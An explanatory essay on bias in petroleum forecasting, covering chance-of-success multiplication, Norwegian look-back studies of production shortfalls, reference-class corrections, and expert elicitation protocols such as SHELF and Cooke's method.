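The earlier example of a prospect that needed four conditions gave a 41% chance of oil. A fuller list might have five: a source rock generated oil, the oil could reach the trap, the trap had formed in time, it contains porous rock, and something seals it. If they are independent and each has a probability of 0.8, the chance of oil is

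0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

Drilling the leaking trap described earlier, with its 17 million recoverable barrels, would cost $60 million. At $8 a barrel and with an 80% chance of development, the prospect is worth about $65 million if the chance of discovery is 60%, and about $36 million if it is 33%. An intuitive guess of 60% would therefore lead the company to drill a well that it should not drill.

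Multiplying solves the problem of adjustment but makes the answer sensitive to small errors. If all five conditions had a probability of 0.9, the chance of oil would be 59%, but if they all had a probability of 0.7, it would be 17%. A geologist whose estimates are all ten points too low, or all ten points too high, will therefore be badly wrong about the prospect, even though each estimate looks reasonable.

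How she divides up the conditions also matters. She might split the seal into the rock above the trap and the fault beside it, and give each 0.8 because that is what she gave everything else. The chance of oil then falls from 33% to 26%, although she has learned nothing new. Splitting had the opposite effect in the medals exercise, where it raised a category's probability. If 0.8 is right for the whole seal, its two parts should average about 0.9.

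Independence is a strong assumption too. Five conditions with a probability of 0.8 each could have a joint probability as high as 0.8, if they always hold or fail together, or as low as zero, if at least one fails in every case. To avoid assuming independence, the geologist can estimate each probability given that the earlier conditions hold. For example, if the trap exists only because a fault moved late, the geologist should ask how likely it is that oil was still moving by then. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the correct joint probability whether or not the conditions are independent.

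People can also reach similar overall probabilities for incompatible reasons. *Mitigating Variability in Uncertainty and Risk?* reports a study in which several people assessed the same prospect and put its chance of success at 22% to 25%. One thought the main risk was the trap, another thought it was the charge (whether oil ever reached the trap), and a third thought it was the reservoir rock.

Their agreement should not reassure the company much, because they could reach the same total while disagreeing about every condition. Suppose each of the three worried about a different condition, gave it a probability of 0.4, and gave 0.77 to each of the other two. Multiplying these gives each of them a total of about 24%. If each has seen a real problem that the others missed, all three conditions deserve 0.4 and the chance is about 6%. If all three worries are exaggerated, every condition deserves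 0.77 and the chance is about 46%. Averaging their totals would give 24% in either case, so the company needs to compare their reasons for each condition before deciding whether to drill.

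## Checking petroleum forecasts against outcomes

After a company has drilled its prospects and developed its fields, it can check how accurate its experts' ranges were. The industry calls this a look-back. Look-backs test forecasts that companies relied on when spending money, whereas the questionnaires in the previous section tested quick answers.

### How a look-back works

The reviewer first chooses the date of the forecast to check. Companies revise their forecasts every year, and a revision made after the first wells start producing will be closer to the outcome. For a new field, the right one is the forecast the company held at the final investment decision, when it committed to paying for the platform and wells.

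She then matches the forecast to the outcome of the same project. If the company drills ten extra wells in the sixth year, production after that includes oil that the original plan didn't promise. Two simple measures follow:

attainment = actual production ÷ mean forecast

hit rate = number of outcomes inside their 80% ranges ÷ number of forecasts

With unbiased forecasts, attainment should average about 1 and the hit rate about 0.8. Counting the misses on each side also helps, because outcomes fall above and below equally often when ranges are too narrow but well centred, and mostly below when forecasts are too high.

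Even a small number of forecasts was enough to detect moderate and extreme biases in simulations by Alarfaj (2018), reported in *Measuring and Improving the Reliability of Probabilistic Assessments in Petroleum Engineering*. More forecasts usually gave a more accurate measurement.

### Production from Norwegian fields

Companies rarely publish their production forecasts, but Norway's offshore regulator requires operators to submit them, with a low, a mean and a high figure for every year of a field's life. The regulator gave researchers access on condition that they did not name fields or companies. The resulting paper, *Production Forecasting* (Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues, 2020), was the first public study of such probabilistic forecasts.

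The study started with 85 fields approved between 1995 and 2017. Missing and poor data reduced these to 56, and only 32 had usable low and high estimates. The researchers removed the effect of late starts by counting from the year each field actually began producing. They then compared forecast and actual oil production over the first four years, which matter most to a project's value and usually come before any major new investment.

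Production fell below the mean forecast in 27 of the 32 fields (84%). It fell below the low estimate in 59% of the fields, when it should have done so in only 10%. About 30% of the fields produced less than half of the mean forecast. The 80% range contained the outcome in only ten fields (31%). With so few fields, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 49%, which is still far below 80%.

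The study probably overstates how narrow the ranges were. Operators gave a range for each year, and Bratvold and colleagues built a four-year range by adding the yearly variances. This is correct only if a bad first year doesn't make a bad second year more likely, but a reservoir that flows poorly in one year will often flow poorly in the next. If production in four equally uncertain years were perfectly correlated, the correct four-year range would be about twice as wide as theirs. The early guidelines also didn't specify what probability the low and high figures should represent, so some operators may not have meant them as 10th and 90th percentiles.

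A larger study, *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022), examined 71 fields that started producing between 1995 and 2020. It avoids most of the first problem because it mainly uses the operators' own forecasts of cumulative production. The table compares the two studies' results, with start-up delays removed from both.

| | Unbiased forecasts | 32 fields, after 4 years | 71 fields, after 2 years | 66 fields, after 4 years |
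|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low estimate | 10% | 59% | almost 60% | about 40% |
| Inside the 80% range | 80% | 31% | about 25% | about 50% |
| Above the high estimate | 10% | 10% | about 15% | about 10% |

The hit rate of about 50% after four years is the fairest single figure, because differences in start date distort the two-year figure more. The forecasts give only the year in which production should start, so a field expected in January that starts in November has produced for 14 months by the end of its second calendar year instead of 24. These differences add scatter that has little to do with the reservoir, and they matter less over longer periods.

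Average production was 75% to 85% of the mean forecast between the second and fifth years. Nesvold and Bratvold also lowered every forecast by the average shortfall to see whether the ranges would then have been wide enough. This adjustment reduced the number of outcomes below the low estimate but increased the number above the high estimate by about as much, so the hit rate hardly changed. The forecasts were therefore too high, and their ranges were too narrow.

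Late starts added to the shortfall. In the earlier study, 69% of projects started late and 17% started early, with an average delay of 202 days. Measured against the original schedule, the 71 fields had produced only about 60% of the mean forecast by the end of the second forecast year. Nesvold and Bratvold discounted the first four years' oil at 8.5% a year, so earlier barrels counted for more. The fields delivered 76% of the forecast value when delays were excluded and 69% when they were included, so delays accounted for only about a quarter of the loss.

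Begg summarises the Norwegian evidence as about 500 forecasts from 1995 to 2021, with production 15% to 22% below forecast and 26% to 50% of outcomes inside the 80% ranges. These forecasts almost certainly come from only 71 fields, because the 71-field data set has 71 forecasts for the second year of production, 69 for the third and so on down to 37 for the tenth, a total of 498. Checking one field nine times gives much less information than checking nine fields, because a field that is behind forecast after three years will usually still be behind after four.

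Operators don't seem to have improved. In the 2020 study, the average shortfall shrank from about half of the forecast in 1996 to zero by 2008, then returned to about half by 2017. The figures for the last few years are based on fewer than four years of production. Bratvold still described the bias as persistent in a June 2025 talk listed in the programme of FORCE's *Decision Quality Seminar*, an industry event in Stavanger.

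#### Other records of production and reserves

The Norwegian shortfall is not unusual. According to the conference abstract *Production Forecasting Optimism*, a 2011 study by Nandurdikar and Wallace found that nearly 150 major projects produced 75% of what was forecast. Nesvold and Bratvold give the figure from the same study as about 80% after four years. The study's project teams rated 75% of their own forecasts "good" or "excellent", but production fell about as far short in those projects as in the rest.

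Estimates of reserves, the total volume a company expects to recover commercially, show a similar error. Carstens (2021), in *BAD NEWS*, reports a consultant's review of some 40 Norwegian fields that had started producing since 2010. On average, the estimates made at approval were almost 20% higher than those made after start-up.

Results for North American reserves are more mixed. Ryder Scott's *Recent studies measure bias in production forecasts* summarises a study by Gomez and colleagues of reserve revisions that companies reported between 2007 and 2017. Canadian companies were moderately overconfident but slightly pessimistic overall. US companies revised proved reserves upwards only 51% of the time, although the definition of proved reserves implies that about 90% of these estimates should prove too low. These figures show that petroleum engineers aren't always optimistic. They don't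 contradict the Norwegian results, because they cover companies already reporting reserves to investors and measure later revisions rather than final production.

### Exploration wells before and after drilling

A look-back on exploration has to test the chance of success separately from the volumes. The chance of success is hard to check with only a few wells. A company that drills 25 independent prospects, each with a 25% chance, should expect about six discoveries, but anywhere from three to ten would not be unusual. In the 25 Lundin wells that Milkov compared with past results, explorers had put the chance of success too low, but a sample this small is weak evidence about explorers in general. Westwood, an energy consultancy, notes that the fall in exploration after the 2014 oil price crash has made it even harder for companies to collect results from enough wells.

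Errors in volume are easier to see. Since 1998, Norwegian operators have reported their estimates for each wildcat, a well drilled into an untested structure, along with the results six months after drilling. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Exploration look-back analyses* describes a study of prospects drilled between 1998 and 2007. Companies had again overstated the volumes, even though most prospects were based on three-dimensional seismic data.

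Westwood found that 45% of discoveries in frontier areas were smaller than the low estimate, compared with an expected 10%. The high estimates it reviewed averaged 8.3 times the low ones, but GEO ExPro reported that many exploration departments expect a ratio of 40 to 50 in frontier areas. Narrow ranges explain only part of the error. If volumes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a ratio of 45 around the same middle value would put only about a quarter of discoveries below the old low estimate, not 45%, so the middle values must have been too high as well.

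The volume reported after a discovery well is an estimate, and it can change. In 2023 the operator of the Carmen discovery in the North Sea announced between 120 and 230 million barrels of oil equivalent, a unit that combines oil and gas. Offshore Engineer's *DNO Trims Estimates for Giant North Sea Gas-Condensate Discovery* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to between 21 and 107 million after a further well was drilled, which puts the new range entirely below the old one. A look-back six months after the discovery could have used the earlier range and recorded a major success.

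### Why forecasts can be too high

#### Incentives

Bratvold and colleagues divide the possible causes of optimistic forecasts into "delusion", meaning honest mistakes, and "deception", meaning deliberate exaggeration to get a project approved. They suspect some deception because forecasts seemed more optimistic when oil prices had been low. At low prices, a project needs a higher production forecast to look profitable.

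This evidence is weak because it relies on comparing oil prices with a smoothed curve of the average error, and two slowly changing curves can easily match by accident. Four different time lags were also tried, and the match was poor without one. Nesvold and Bratvold tested 16 characteristics of the fields in the larger data set. The oil price two years before approval did not predict the error, and neither did field size, water depth, reservoir complexity or most of the others. Reservoir quality was a possible exception, but the regulator updates its descriptions of quality after production begins, so a field's disappointing production may have led to a worse description. With only 66 fields, the tests could also have missed modest effects.

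The North American reserves are at least consistent with a role for incentives. Ryder Scott, which audits reserves, says the US securities regulator disapproves of repeated downward revisions. That gives a company a reason to be cautious when it reports reserves to investors, whereas it has an incentive to be optimistic when it wants a platform approved. But it also knows much more about a field by the time it files regular reserves reports.

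#### Choosing the highest estimate

Forecasts for approved projects can be too high even if nobody is biased. Suppose several fields would each produce 50 million barrels. An engineer's estimates are right on average, and her errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 million barrels. Her 80% ranges extend about 13 million barrels either side of each estimate, which is as wide as they should be. The company can afford only one field, so it develops the one with the highest estimate, which is probably above 50 million barrels.

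| Fields competing | Average winning estimate (million barrels) | Production below forecast | Outcome below the range | Outcome inside the range | Outcome above the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 2 | 55.6 | 10% | 19% | 80% | 1% |
| 5 | 61.6 | 19% | 41% | 59% | almost none |
| 10 | 65.4 | 24% | 65% | 35% | almost none |

The winning field is usually one the engineer has overestimated. With five fields competing, production is 19% below forecast and 41% of outcomes fall below the range, much like the Norwegian results after four years. Selection could therefore produce a shortfall of this size. But it leaves almost no outcomes above the range, while about 10% of the Norwegian fields produced more than their high estimates, so the Norwegian ranges must also have been too narrow.

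The example exaggerates the effect because all its fields are equally good. When fields differ, the highest estimate often belongs to a field that really is better. The Norwegian records can't show how strong the effect was, because they include only approved projects.

Carmen may be another example of selection. It was news because the first estimate made it the largest Norwegian discovery in a decade, and the largest of many uncertain estimates is likely to be too high.

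An engineer can prevent this disappointment by pulling each estimate towards the average for similar fields, as in the earlier porosity example. If she knew that fields of this kind yield about 50 million barrels and hardly vary, she would not believe her own figure of 62 million.

#### Models and missing problems

Reservoir models can also make forecasts too optimistic. A model built from large blocks may average away thin layers of shale that obstruct oil, so it flows more easily in the model than in the real reservoir. A conference abstract also titled *Production Forecasting* (2019) attributes optimistic forecasts to sparse data, the limitations of reservoir models and human bias. It reports that projects with reservoir problems, such as less oil or more compartments than expected, produced only about 55% of what was forecast. But analysts identified those problems afterwards, and projects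 with known problems will look worse than average.

Bratvold and colleagues reject bad luck as an explanation, because luck should produce pleasant surprises as often as unpleasant ones. They concede that nobody can predict which problem will affect a particular field. A forecaster can still learn from earlier fields how often something goes wrong, and include that in the forecast.

### What the records say about the heuristics

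Look-backs measure the size and direction of errors, but they don't show how the forecasters reached their figures. All three heuristics could contribute to the Norwegian results. Engineers may find it easier to imagine a field working as planned than to think of all the ways it could go wrong (availability). They may judge a project by how closely it resembles a successful one and neglect the base rate of shortfalls (representativeness). Or they may start from a base case and set the low and high estimates too close to it (anchoring).

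Nesvold and Bratvold (2022), in *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts*, tried to correct the operators' forecasts, once using all three figures and once using only the mean. The low and high estimates added almost nothing to the correction. This fits anchoring particularly well, since we'd expect it if engineers had put the same rough margin around every base case. But they could have done that to save time, and Bratvold and colleagues suspect that some operators entered the expected value in all three boxes.

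The regulator's files could support a better test. Operators submit a new forecast every year, so researchers could look for the runs of downward revisions that anchoring on last year's estimate would produce. They would still have to rule out other causes, such as managers' reluctance to announce large cuts.

### Correcting forecasts from past errors

Reference-class forecasting starts from the outcomes of similar past projects (Kahneman's "outside view") instead of the details of the new one (his "inside view"). The forecaster chooses a group of comparable projects, finds how they turned out, and places the new project in that distribution. The method applies a base rate to a quantity and, like any use of base rates, depends on choosing the right group.

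Nesvold and Bratvold built a very simple version from 19 abandoned Norwegian fields, most of which started producing before 1995:

1. They scaled each field's production history to the same length and the same total volume, leaving only its shape.
2. They averaged the shapes, giving more weight to fields closer in size to the new one.
3. They stretched the average to the new field's expected lifetime and total volume.
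4. They multiplied the resulting cumulative forecast by 0.4 for the low estimate and 1.6 for the high one.

This forecast was much better calibrated than the operators' own, and its average was close to actual production. Nesvold and Bratvold call it a "zero-skill" forecast, but it takes the total volume from the operator, so it relies on the operator's geologists and engineers. Its success suggests that much of the early error came from expecting fields to reach full production sooner than they did. This fits the finding that average production caught up with the forecasts after about ten years, although extra investment contributed to that.

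They also tried correcting the operators' forecasts directly. For the early years, they had to multiply the mean by 0.7 to 0.9, and suitable low and high estimates were about 0.3 and 1.1 to 1.3 times the original mean. If an operator forecasts a mean of 20 million barrels over four years, with a range of 16 to 24 million, the corrected mean would be about 16 million and the range about 6 to 24 million. The correction widens the range mostly on the low side.

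To test the corrections, the researchers repeatedly calculated them from 90% of the fields and applied them to the other 10%. The corrected forecasts were no longer optimistic, and outcomes no longer fell outside the ranges too often. However, with a random split, a correction can be calculated from fields developed after the ones it is tested on, and a real forecaster wouldn't have that data. When the researchers used fields that started by 2013 to correct forecasts for later ones, the ranges improved, but the forecasts were still well above actual production because optimism had grown and the old correction was too small.

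In *An analysis of the petroleum industry’s inability to deliver on early production*, Petutschnig (2019) tested a similar correction on Norwegian data and found that it clearly improved the forecasts. Petutschnig also tried a Bayesian version, which starts with the distribution of past outcomes and treats the company's forecast as uncertain evidence. On average, this version lowered the forecast mean and widened the forecast range. These results support the method but do not independently confirm it, because they come from many of the same fields.

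A company should therefore keep updating its correction. Alarfaj found that forecasts were better calibrated when engineers updated them often and adjusted them using the latest measurements of bias. In his simulations, ranges that were too wide harmed a portfolio of projects as much as ranges that were too narrow, so doubling every range to be safe is a poor solution.

Forecasters may also inflate their forecasts to offset the correction. If engineers know that head office will cut every forecast by 20%, those who want their project approved can raise their forecast by 25% first and still end up with the figure they wanted. A company can discourage this by keeping each team's forecasting record and using it when the team proposes its next project.

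### What do the errors cost?

*Modeling the Economic Impact of Cognitive Biases on Oil and Gas Decisions* (Welsh, Begg and Bratvold, 2007) contains the best-known calculation, for the project described earlier whose expected value fell from $246 million to a loss of $10 million after a correction for overconfidence. The inputs had the right averages but were "30% overconfident", meaning that their 80% ranges had only a 50% chance of containing the true value. The expert's 10th percentile was therefore really the 25th and, if the errors follow a bell curve, the correct ranges are 1.9 times as wide as the stated ones.

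The model also assumes that the company chooses its development plan according to its estimate of the oil volume. Value is not proportional to the inputs, so wider ranges can lower it, as in the earlier platform example. A company that could expand its platform cheaply would lose less.

Petutschnig gives the starting value as $346 million, but the paper's own summary describes a mistake of $259 million, which fits Begg's figure of $246 million much better.

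The 30% figure is realistic, since about half of the Norwegian outcomes fell inside their 80% ranges after four years. But that hit rate is for production forecasts, while the model applies overconfidence to the inputs. The model also leaves out the forecasts' tendency to be too high. It shows that overconfidence can make a bad project look good, but not how often this happens.

Welsh and colleagues modelled two other problems. Availability bias made a project with an expected loss of $55 million appear to be worth up to $329 million. Relying on the best of five experts, instead of combining the judgements of all five, could change the estimated value by up to $125 million, because combining them reduced overconfidence by 10%. These figures also depend on how the researchers chose to represent each bias.

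Bratvold and colleagues cite an estimate by Mohus that Norwegian developments between 1995 and 2017 lost 474 billion kroner, or about $57 billion, through cost overruns, delays and low production. Begg attributes about 199 billion kroner of this to low production. A forecasting error causes a loss only to the extent that the company could have gained more by choosing a different plan or project. If a field forecast to produce 100 million barrels produces 80 million, an accurate forecast would not have added the other 20 million to the reservoir.

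People in the field also repeat a much larger figure, that bias costs the oil and gas industry $30 billion a year. It goes back to *Connecting with the reservoir*, a 2002 article by Goode in an Australian petroleum journal. Goode wrote that, according to experts, the industry wastes about 25% of its annual spending on exploration and production, or roughly $30 billion. The article doesn't name the experts or explain the calculation.

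The passage is about incomplete and unverified data from wells and facilities, and argues that better access to data would improve decisions. It doesn't mention anchoring or overconfidence. But a later paper co-written by Welsh cited Goode for the claim that such biases contribute to a loss of $30 billion a year. Goode's article supports only the claim that some unnamed experts thought the industry wasted about that much, for whatever reason.

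## Running an elicitation that limits the biases

A company can correct a biased forecast afterwards, but it can also try to elicit a better one from its experts. Elicitation protocols set out how to choose the experts, question them and combine their answers. One of the best known is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). In *Tony O'Hagan's Research*, O'Hagan explains that he and Jeremy Oakley released it in 2008 because there was almost no training material for people who wanted to run an elicitation.

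The main alternatives are Cooke's protocol, probabilistic Delphi and IDEA, a two-round version of Delphi whose name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate.

| | What each expert gives | Contact between experts | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | Plausible limits, then usually a median and quartiles | Discussion, preferably face to face | The group agrees on one distribution |
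| Cooke | A median and two outer percentiles, often the 5th and 95th | Little or none | Average weighted by scores on questions with known answers |
| Probabilistic Delphi | Often the same as SHELF | Anonymous feedback between rounds | Average, often with equal weights |
| IDEA | Flexible, usually limits first | Discussion between two private rounds | Average with equal or score-based weights |

These procedures target some biases more than others. *Review of SEE guidelines* covers 16 sets of instructions for structured expert elicitation published between 1990 and 2018. Ten discuss anchoring and nine overconfidence, but only six discuss availability and four representativeness. A company worried about neglected base rates may have to add its own safeguards.

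### Preparing the experts and the question

O'Hagan's worked example in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* is a one-day SHELF workshop that he ran in July 2014 as part of Horizon 2035, a Centre for Workforce Intelligence (CfWI) project to advise the UK Department of Health on future demand for health services. CfWI's *Horizon 2035 Future demand for skills* projected that demand for health and care workers' time could grow by 1.3% a year, more than twice as fast as the population. The experts at the workshop judged how common long-term physical conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, would be in 2035 among people aged 85 and over. O'Hagan changed some details of the workshop to make his points clearer, so his account is a better guide to the method than to what happened that day.

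CfWI had used Delphi before. In slides about the project, Willis lists "Too many Delphi questions!" among its embarrassing problems and presents SHELF as the first solution.

O'Hagan recommends four to eight experts. The workshop had five: a statistician who modelled chronic disease, a director of public health, an allied health professions officer, a health policy analyst and an epidemiologist. O'Hagan advises against inviting anyone who will naturally defer to someone else in the group. If a junior geologist always agrees with her chief, a company that invites both gets only one opinion but may count it as two. He would ask an eminent expert with immovable views to send them in writing.

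Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report that five to twelve experts are enough for a fairly stable average. With fewer than five, one unusual answer can move the result a lot. They also cite research in which credentials and peer recommendations did not predict how well people judged uncertain facts, which is a good reason not to fill the panel by seniority.

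#### The evidence dossier

Before a SHELF workshop, the client collects the relevant evidence in a dossier, and the experts read a draft and add anything missing. The facilitator goes through the dossier again at the workshop and encourages the experts to cite it when they explain their figures. O'Hagan considers the dossier a key tool against availability bias because it keeps old and second-hand evidence as fresh in the experts' minds as evidence they collected themselves.

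IDEA's guidelines recommend giving experts background information between the two rounds instead. The first estimates then reflect what each expert separately knows, so a flaw in the dossier can't affect all of them. But an expert who has forgotten an important study will give a worse first estimate, and may then stick to it. Not all users of IDEA follow this recommendation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes an elicitation in which experts received the background information before their first estimates.

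A dossier is also a good place for base rates. For a new Norwegian oil field, it could include the finding that earlier fields produced only 75% to 85% of their mean forecasts between the second and fifth years. The engineers might still argue that their field is different, but they would have to give a reason.

#### Practice and definitions

O'Hagan spent the morning of the workshop on training, a practice elicitation and the dossier, and the experts began work on the over-85s at 14:15. Such training aims to teach people what a median or a quartile is, not how to resist biases. Written instructions may not be enough. In its first attempt at probabilistic Delphi, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) emailed detailed instructions to the experts, whose answers showed that they had either not read them or not fully understood them.

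The experts must also agree on exactly what they are estimating. If one geologist takes "the size of the field" to mean the oil in place and another takes it to mean the recoverable oil, their figures will differ even if they agree about everything underground. In the workshop, the planners needed the number of long-term conditions among people over 85, but O'Hagan asked only for X, the percentage change in the rate since 2012. The number then follows from

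conditions in 2035 = rate per person in 2012 × (1 + X/100) × people aged 85 and over in 2035

CfWI already had official population projections and good data on the 2012 rate, so the experts only had to judge the third quantity, which nobody could look up. Splitting the problem this way is safe if the three quantities are independent, as O'Hagan assumed.

### The private round

In SHELF, each expert first writes down lower and upper plausible limits. The expert should be very surprised if the true value fell outside them, but doesn't have to decide whether they form a 95% or a 99% range. O'Hagan asks for the limits first so that experts consider the full range of possibilities before they settle on a central figure, which he expects to reduce overconfidence. The tests on oil and gas staff and on students gave mixed evidence on whether an early best guess narrows ranges.

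The facilitator then challenges the limits by asking each expert to imagine hearing that the true value has been found just outside her range. The range is wide enough if her first thought is that somebody must have made a mistake, but she should widen it if she thinks the report could well be right.

Next, she gives her median, the value she thinks the truth is equally likely to lie above or below. Finally, she gives her quartiles, the 25th and 75th percentiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts. In an invented example for the workshop question, an expert might give limits of −2% and 12%, a median of 2%, and quartiles of 1% and 4%. She should then be equally willing to bet on a rise of more than 4% and on one between 2% and 4%. If she prefers one bet, she should move the upper quartile.

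Some facilitators let experts spread counters over a row of bins instead. O'Hagan advises against this because people tend to spread probability too evenly over categories and like to arrange the counters in a nice shape.

#### Do anchors at both ends cancel out?

An expert who gives her limits first has two numbers in mind when she chooses her median. O'Hagan acknowledges that both can act as anchors, but argues that their effects "should tend to cancel out". He doesn't cite an experiment that tested this.

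The two pulls cancel only if the median lies halfway between the limits. Suppose a geologist thinks a field could hold from 10 to 500 million barrels, and her real median is 60 million. If the limits pull her 20% of the way towards their midpoint of 255 million, she will give a median of 99 million. This large error makes the field look better than she believes it is.

The error almost disappears if she thinks in ratios. The middle of the range is then about 71 million barrels, because 71 is about seven times 10 and 500 is about seven times 71. The same 20% pull would raise her median only from 60 to 62 million. People may well think about oil volumes this way, but a facilitator can't count on it. The problem could also have arisen in O'Hagan's own workshop, where the experts rejected a symmetrical curve because they thought large increases were more plausible than equally large decreases.

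The anchors are even less likely to cancel for the quartiles. Suppose that an engineer's beliefs about another field follow a bell curve with a median of 50 million barrels, quartiles of 43.3 and 56.7 million, and plausible limits of 27 and 73 million. She has already given the median and limits, so the numbers nearest to the lower quartile are the lower limit and the median. If she moves 20% of the way towards their midpoint, and does the same on the other side, her quartiles become 42.3 and 57.7 million. By her own beliefs, that range has a 56% chance of containing the true value, not 50%. But if she moves each quartile 20% of the way towards the average of all three earlier numbers, the quartiles become 44.6 and 55.4 million, and the chance falls to 41%. So the same amount of anchoring can make her underconfident or overconfident, depending on which numbers she has in mind.

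Another problem with O'Hagan's argument is that an expert may already have learned a colleague's limit, although he says that the only numbers suggested so far have come from the expert herself. Before anyone gives a median, the facilitator finds the lowest and highest limits in the group and points out that all later judgements can stay between them. An expert whose own upper limit was 8% may therefore learn that a colleague's was 20%. This could usefully make her widen her range, but it also gives her an anchor from someone else before the private round is over.

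Hanea and colleagues call the idea that limits improve a best estimate of a one-off probability "a sensible but insufficiently tested intuition". Researchers could run a simple test by asking a random half of the experts for limits first and the other half for the median first, using quantities with skewed distributions, such as the volumes of old discoveries. If the anchors cancel, the two groups should give similar medians.

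#### Quartiles or outer percentiles

In Cooke's protocol, experts usually describe their uncertainty with percentiles such as the 5th and 95th. O'Hagan thinks this is unwise because people barely distinguish a 95% range from one they are almost sure about, as his taxi exercise suggested. Block and Harper's 50% and 90% ranges were similar in width, which supports his view.

One drawback of asking for quartiles is that the extremes, which a company often cares about most, then have to be estimated by fitting a curve. Suppose an engineer gives a median of 50 million barrels and quartiles of 40 and 60 million. A normal distribution that fits these figures has a 99th percentile of 84 million. A Student-t distribution with heavy tails (three degrees of freedom) fits them equally well, but its 99th percentile is 109 million. The engineer has said nothing that favours either curve, and SHELF's software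 does not normally use her plausible limits in the fit. If the extremes matter, the facilitator should show her what the fitted curve implies about them and ask whether she believes it.

As a compromise, the IDEA protocol asks experts to give limits first and then say how confident they are that the truth lies between them. An expert who can only think of a "very likely" range can give that range and then give 70% as her confidence in it, although she may be wrong about the 70% too.

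### Discussion and herding

All these protocols start with private judgements to limit herding, in which experts follow one another's opinions. Baddeley and colleagues argue that sparse data and common mental shortcuts can lead geologists to herd. They compare the geologist's shortcut to that of an investor who knows little about a company and buys its shares because everyone else is buying.

Herding can happen even when everyone reasons sensibly. Suppose eight geologists say aloud, one after another, whether they think a structure formed by thrusting or extension. The two explanations start out equally likely, and each geologist's own reading of the data is independently right two times out of three. The first two say thrusting. The third privately reads the image as extension, but two readings against one leave odds of 2 to 1 on thrusting, so she says thrusting too, and so does everyone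 after her, whatever they see in the data.

The company now has eight geologists who agree, but only the first two opinions contained any information, so the odds on thrusting are 2², or 4 to 1. If the company treats all eight opinions as independent readings, it will put the odds at 2⁸, or 256 to 1. If all eight geologists had written down their readings before anyone spoke, the company could have used every reading.

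In a SHELF workshop, the facilitator reveals the experts' private judgements all at once, and the experts explain why they differ. The facilitator has to draw out quiet members, restrain dominant ones and stop people from repeating themselves. O'Hagan reminds facilitators that an argument doesn't become twice as valid because two people make it. The written record lists the arguments without naming who made them, which should make it easier to disagree with a senior colleague.

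Delphi goes further by keeping the experts anonymous throughout, so they can't defer to a chief geologist because they don't know which answer is hers. But written feedback is a poor substitute for conversation if two experts have understood the question differently, or if one knows that a well log everybody is relying on was faulty. Of the 16 guidelines in the review, eight explicitly recommend meeting face to face, and only EFSA's version of Delphi recommends working remotely. Few studies have compared the two formats, so the preference for meeting in person mostly reflects experience and opinion.

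#### Does discussion help?

Hanea and colleagues report that in experiments with IDEA, discussion could improve individual judgements and usually improved the group's. They also say that a few sets of IDEA data suggest experts anchor strongly on their first answers and move only if they hear good reasons. This is reassuring about herding, but it also suggests a disadvantage of the private round, because an expert who has written down and defended a figure may find it harder to abandon.

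Discussion also makes the experts' second answers less independent. If five experts become more confident because they all heard the same persuasive argument, their agreement is weaker evidence than it was before. Their second answers may still be more accurate, because the argument may be correct.

Polson and Curtis (2010), in *Dynamics of uncertainty in geological interpretation*, studied how a group of geologists' stated certainty changed during discussion. To tell whether the geologists learned something or followed the group, a researcher also needs their private probabilities before and after the discussion, a record of any new evidence, and eventually the right answer. An expert who moves from 30% to 60% after a colleague points out a layer offset she had missed has probably learned something. She may be herding if she moves just as far after hearing only that three colleagues said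 70%, though giving their opinions some weight can be reasonable.

IDEA produces the first part of that record automatically, because each expert gives a second private estimate. SHELF doesn't, because its second round produces only a group judgement. A company that uses SHELF could ask each expert to write down a final private estimate before the group negotiates. This would take five minutes and would show whether the consensus resembles what the experts believe.

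In 2004, Baddeley and colleagues called for methods to detect herding among scientists. They thought elicitation could reduce the effects of herding, but wrote that a reliable way to measure the uncertainty in expert judgements "remains elusive".

### An impartial observer or a formula

Experts will still disagree after a good discussion, but a company usually needs one distribution. In SHELF, the facilitator asks them to set aside their own opinions and judge what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing everyone's figures and hearing the arguments. This observer would give more weight to the better arguments but would not agree completely with anyone. EFSA used the same idea in *Dietary reference values for sodium*, which describes the final judgement as that of an impartial expert who knows the range of individual judgements and the reasons for them.

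The imaginary observer lets experts agree on a distribution without pretending to have changed their minds. O'Hagan says that, in his experience, experts have never failed to settle on one. This is evidence that the method is workable, but the agreed distribution may still be a poor compromise.

O'Hagan recommends changing the form of the question at this stage. If the facilitator asks for the observer's median, the experts tend to haggle over their own medians. The facilitator can instead name three values and ask for the probability that the true value lies above or below each. O'Hagan avoids this in the private round because the values would act as anchors, but by now the experts have heard so many numbers that he doesn't expect three more to matter.

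#### One in five

In the 2014 workshop, the group gave a probability of 0.2 that the rate of long-term conditions would rise by more than 4%, although four of the five experts had privately given at least 0.25. Even if the fifth had given zero, the average of the five private answers would have been at least (4 × 0.25 + 0)/5, or 0.2. The group's answer was therefore almost certainly below the average of the private ones.

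O'Hagan admits that 0.2 seems small. He says he questioned it at the time and the experts had reasons for keeping it, but nobody wrote those reasons down, so readers can't check them. The discussion may have exposed a flaw in the argument for a large increase, or it may have led to groupthink, in which the wish to agree makes a group overconfident. O'Hagan tells facilitators to watch for a group distribution that is narrower than the spread of individual opinions without good reason. An equal-weight average would have avoided this problem, but it would also have ignored whatever the experts learned from one another.

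The group then tried a Student-t distribution but rejected it because it was symmetrical. They chose a lognormal curve instead, which has a long upper tail, and shifted it to start at −2%. O'Hagan pointed out that this gave zero probability to a fall of more than 2%, and the experts accepted that as close enough. It may have been, but zero probability is a strong claim about 2035. If a fall in illness had mattered to the calculation, it would have been worth spending another 15 minutes on the lower limit.

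#### Weights based on performance

Cooke's protocol replaces the negotiation with a test. Alongside the real questions, experts answer others from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst scores each expert on these and calculates

weight ∝ calibration score × information score

The information score is higher for narrower ranges. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. An expert whose calibration score falls below a chosen threshold can receive zero weight.

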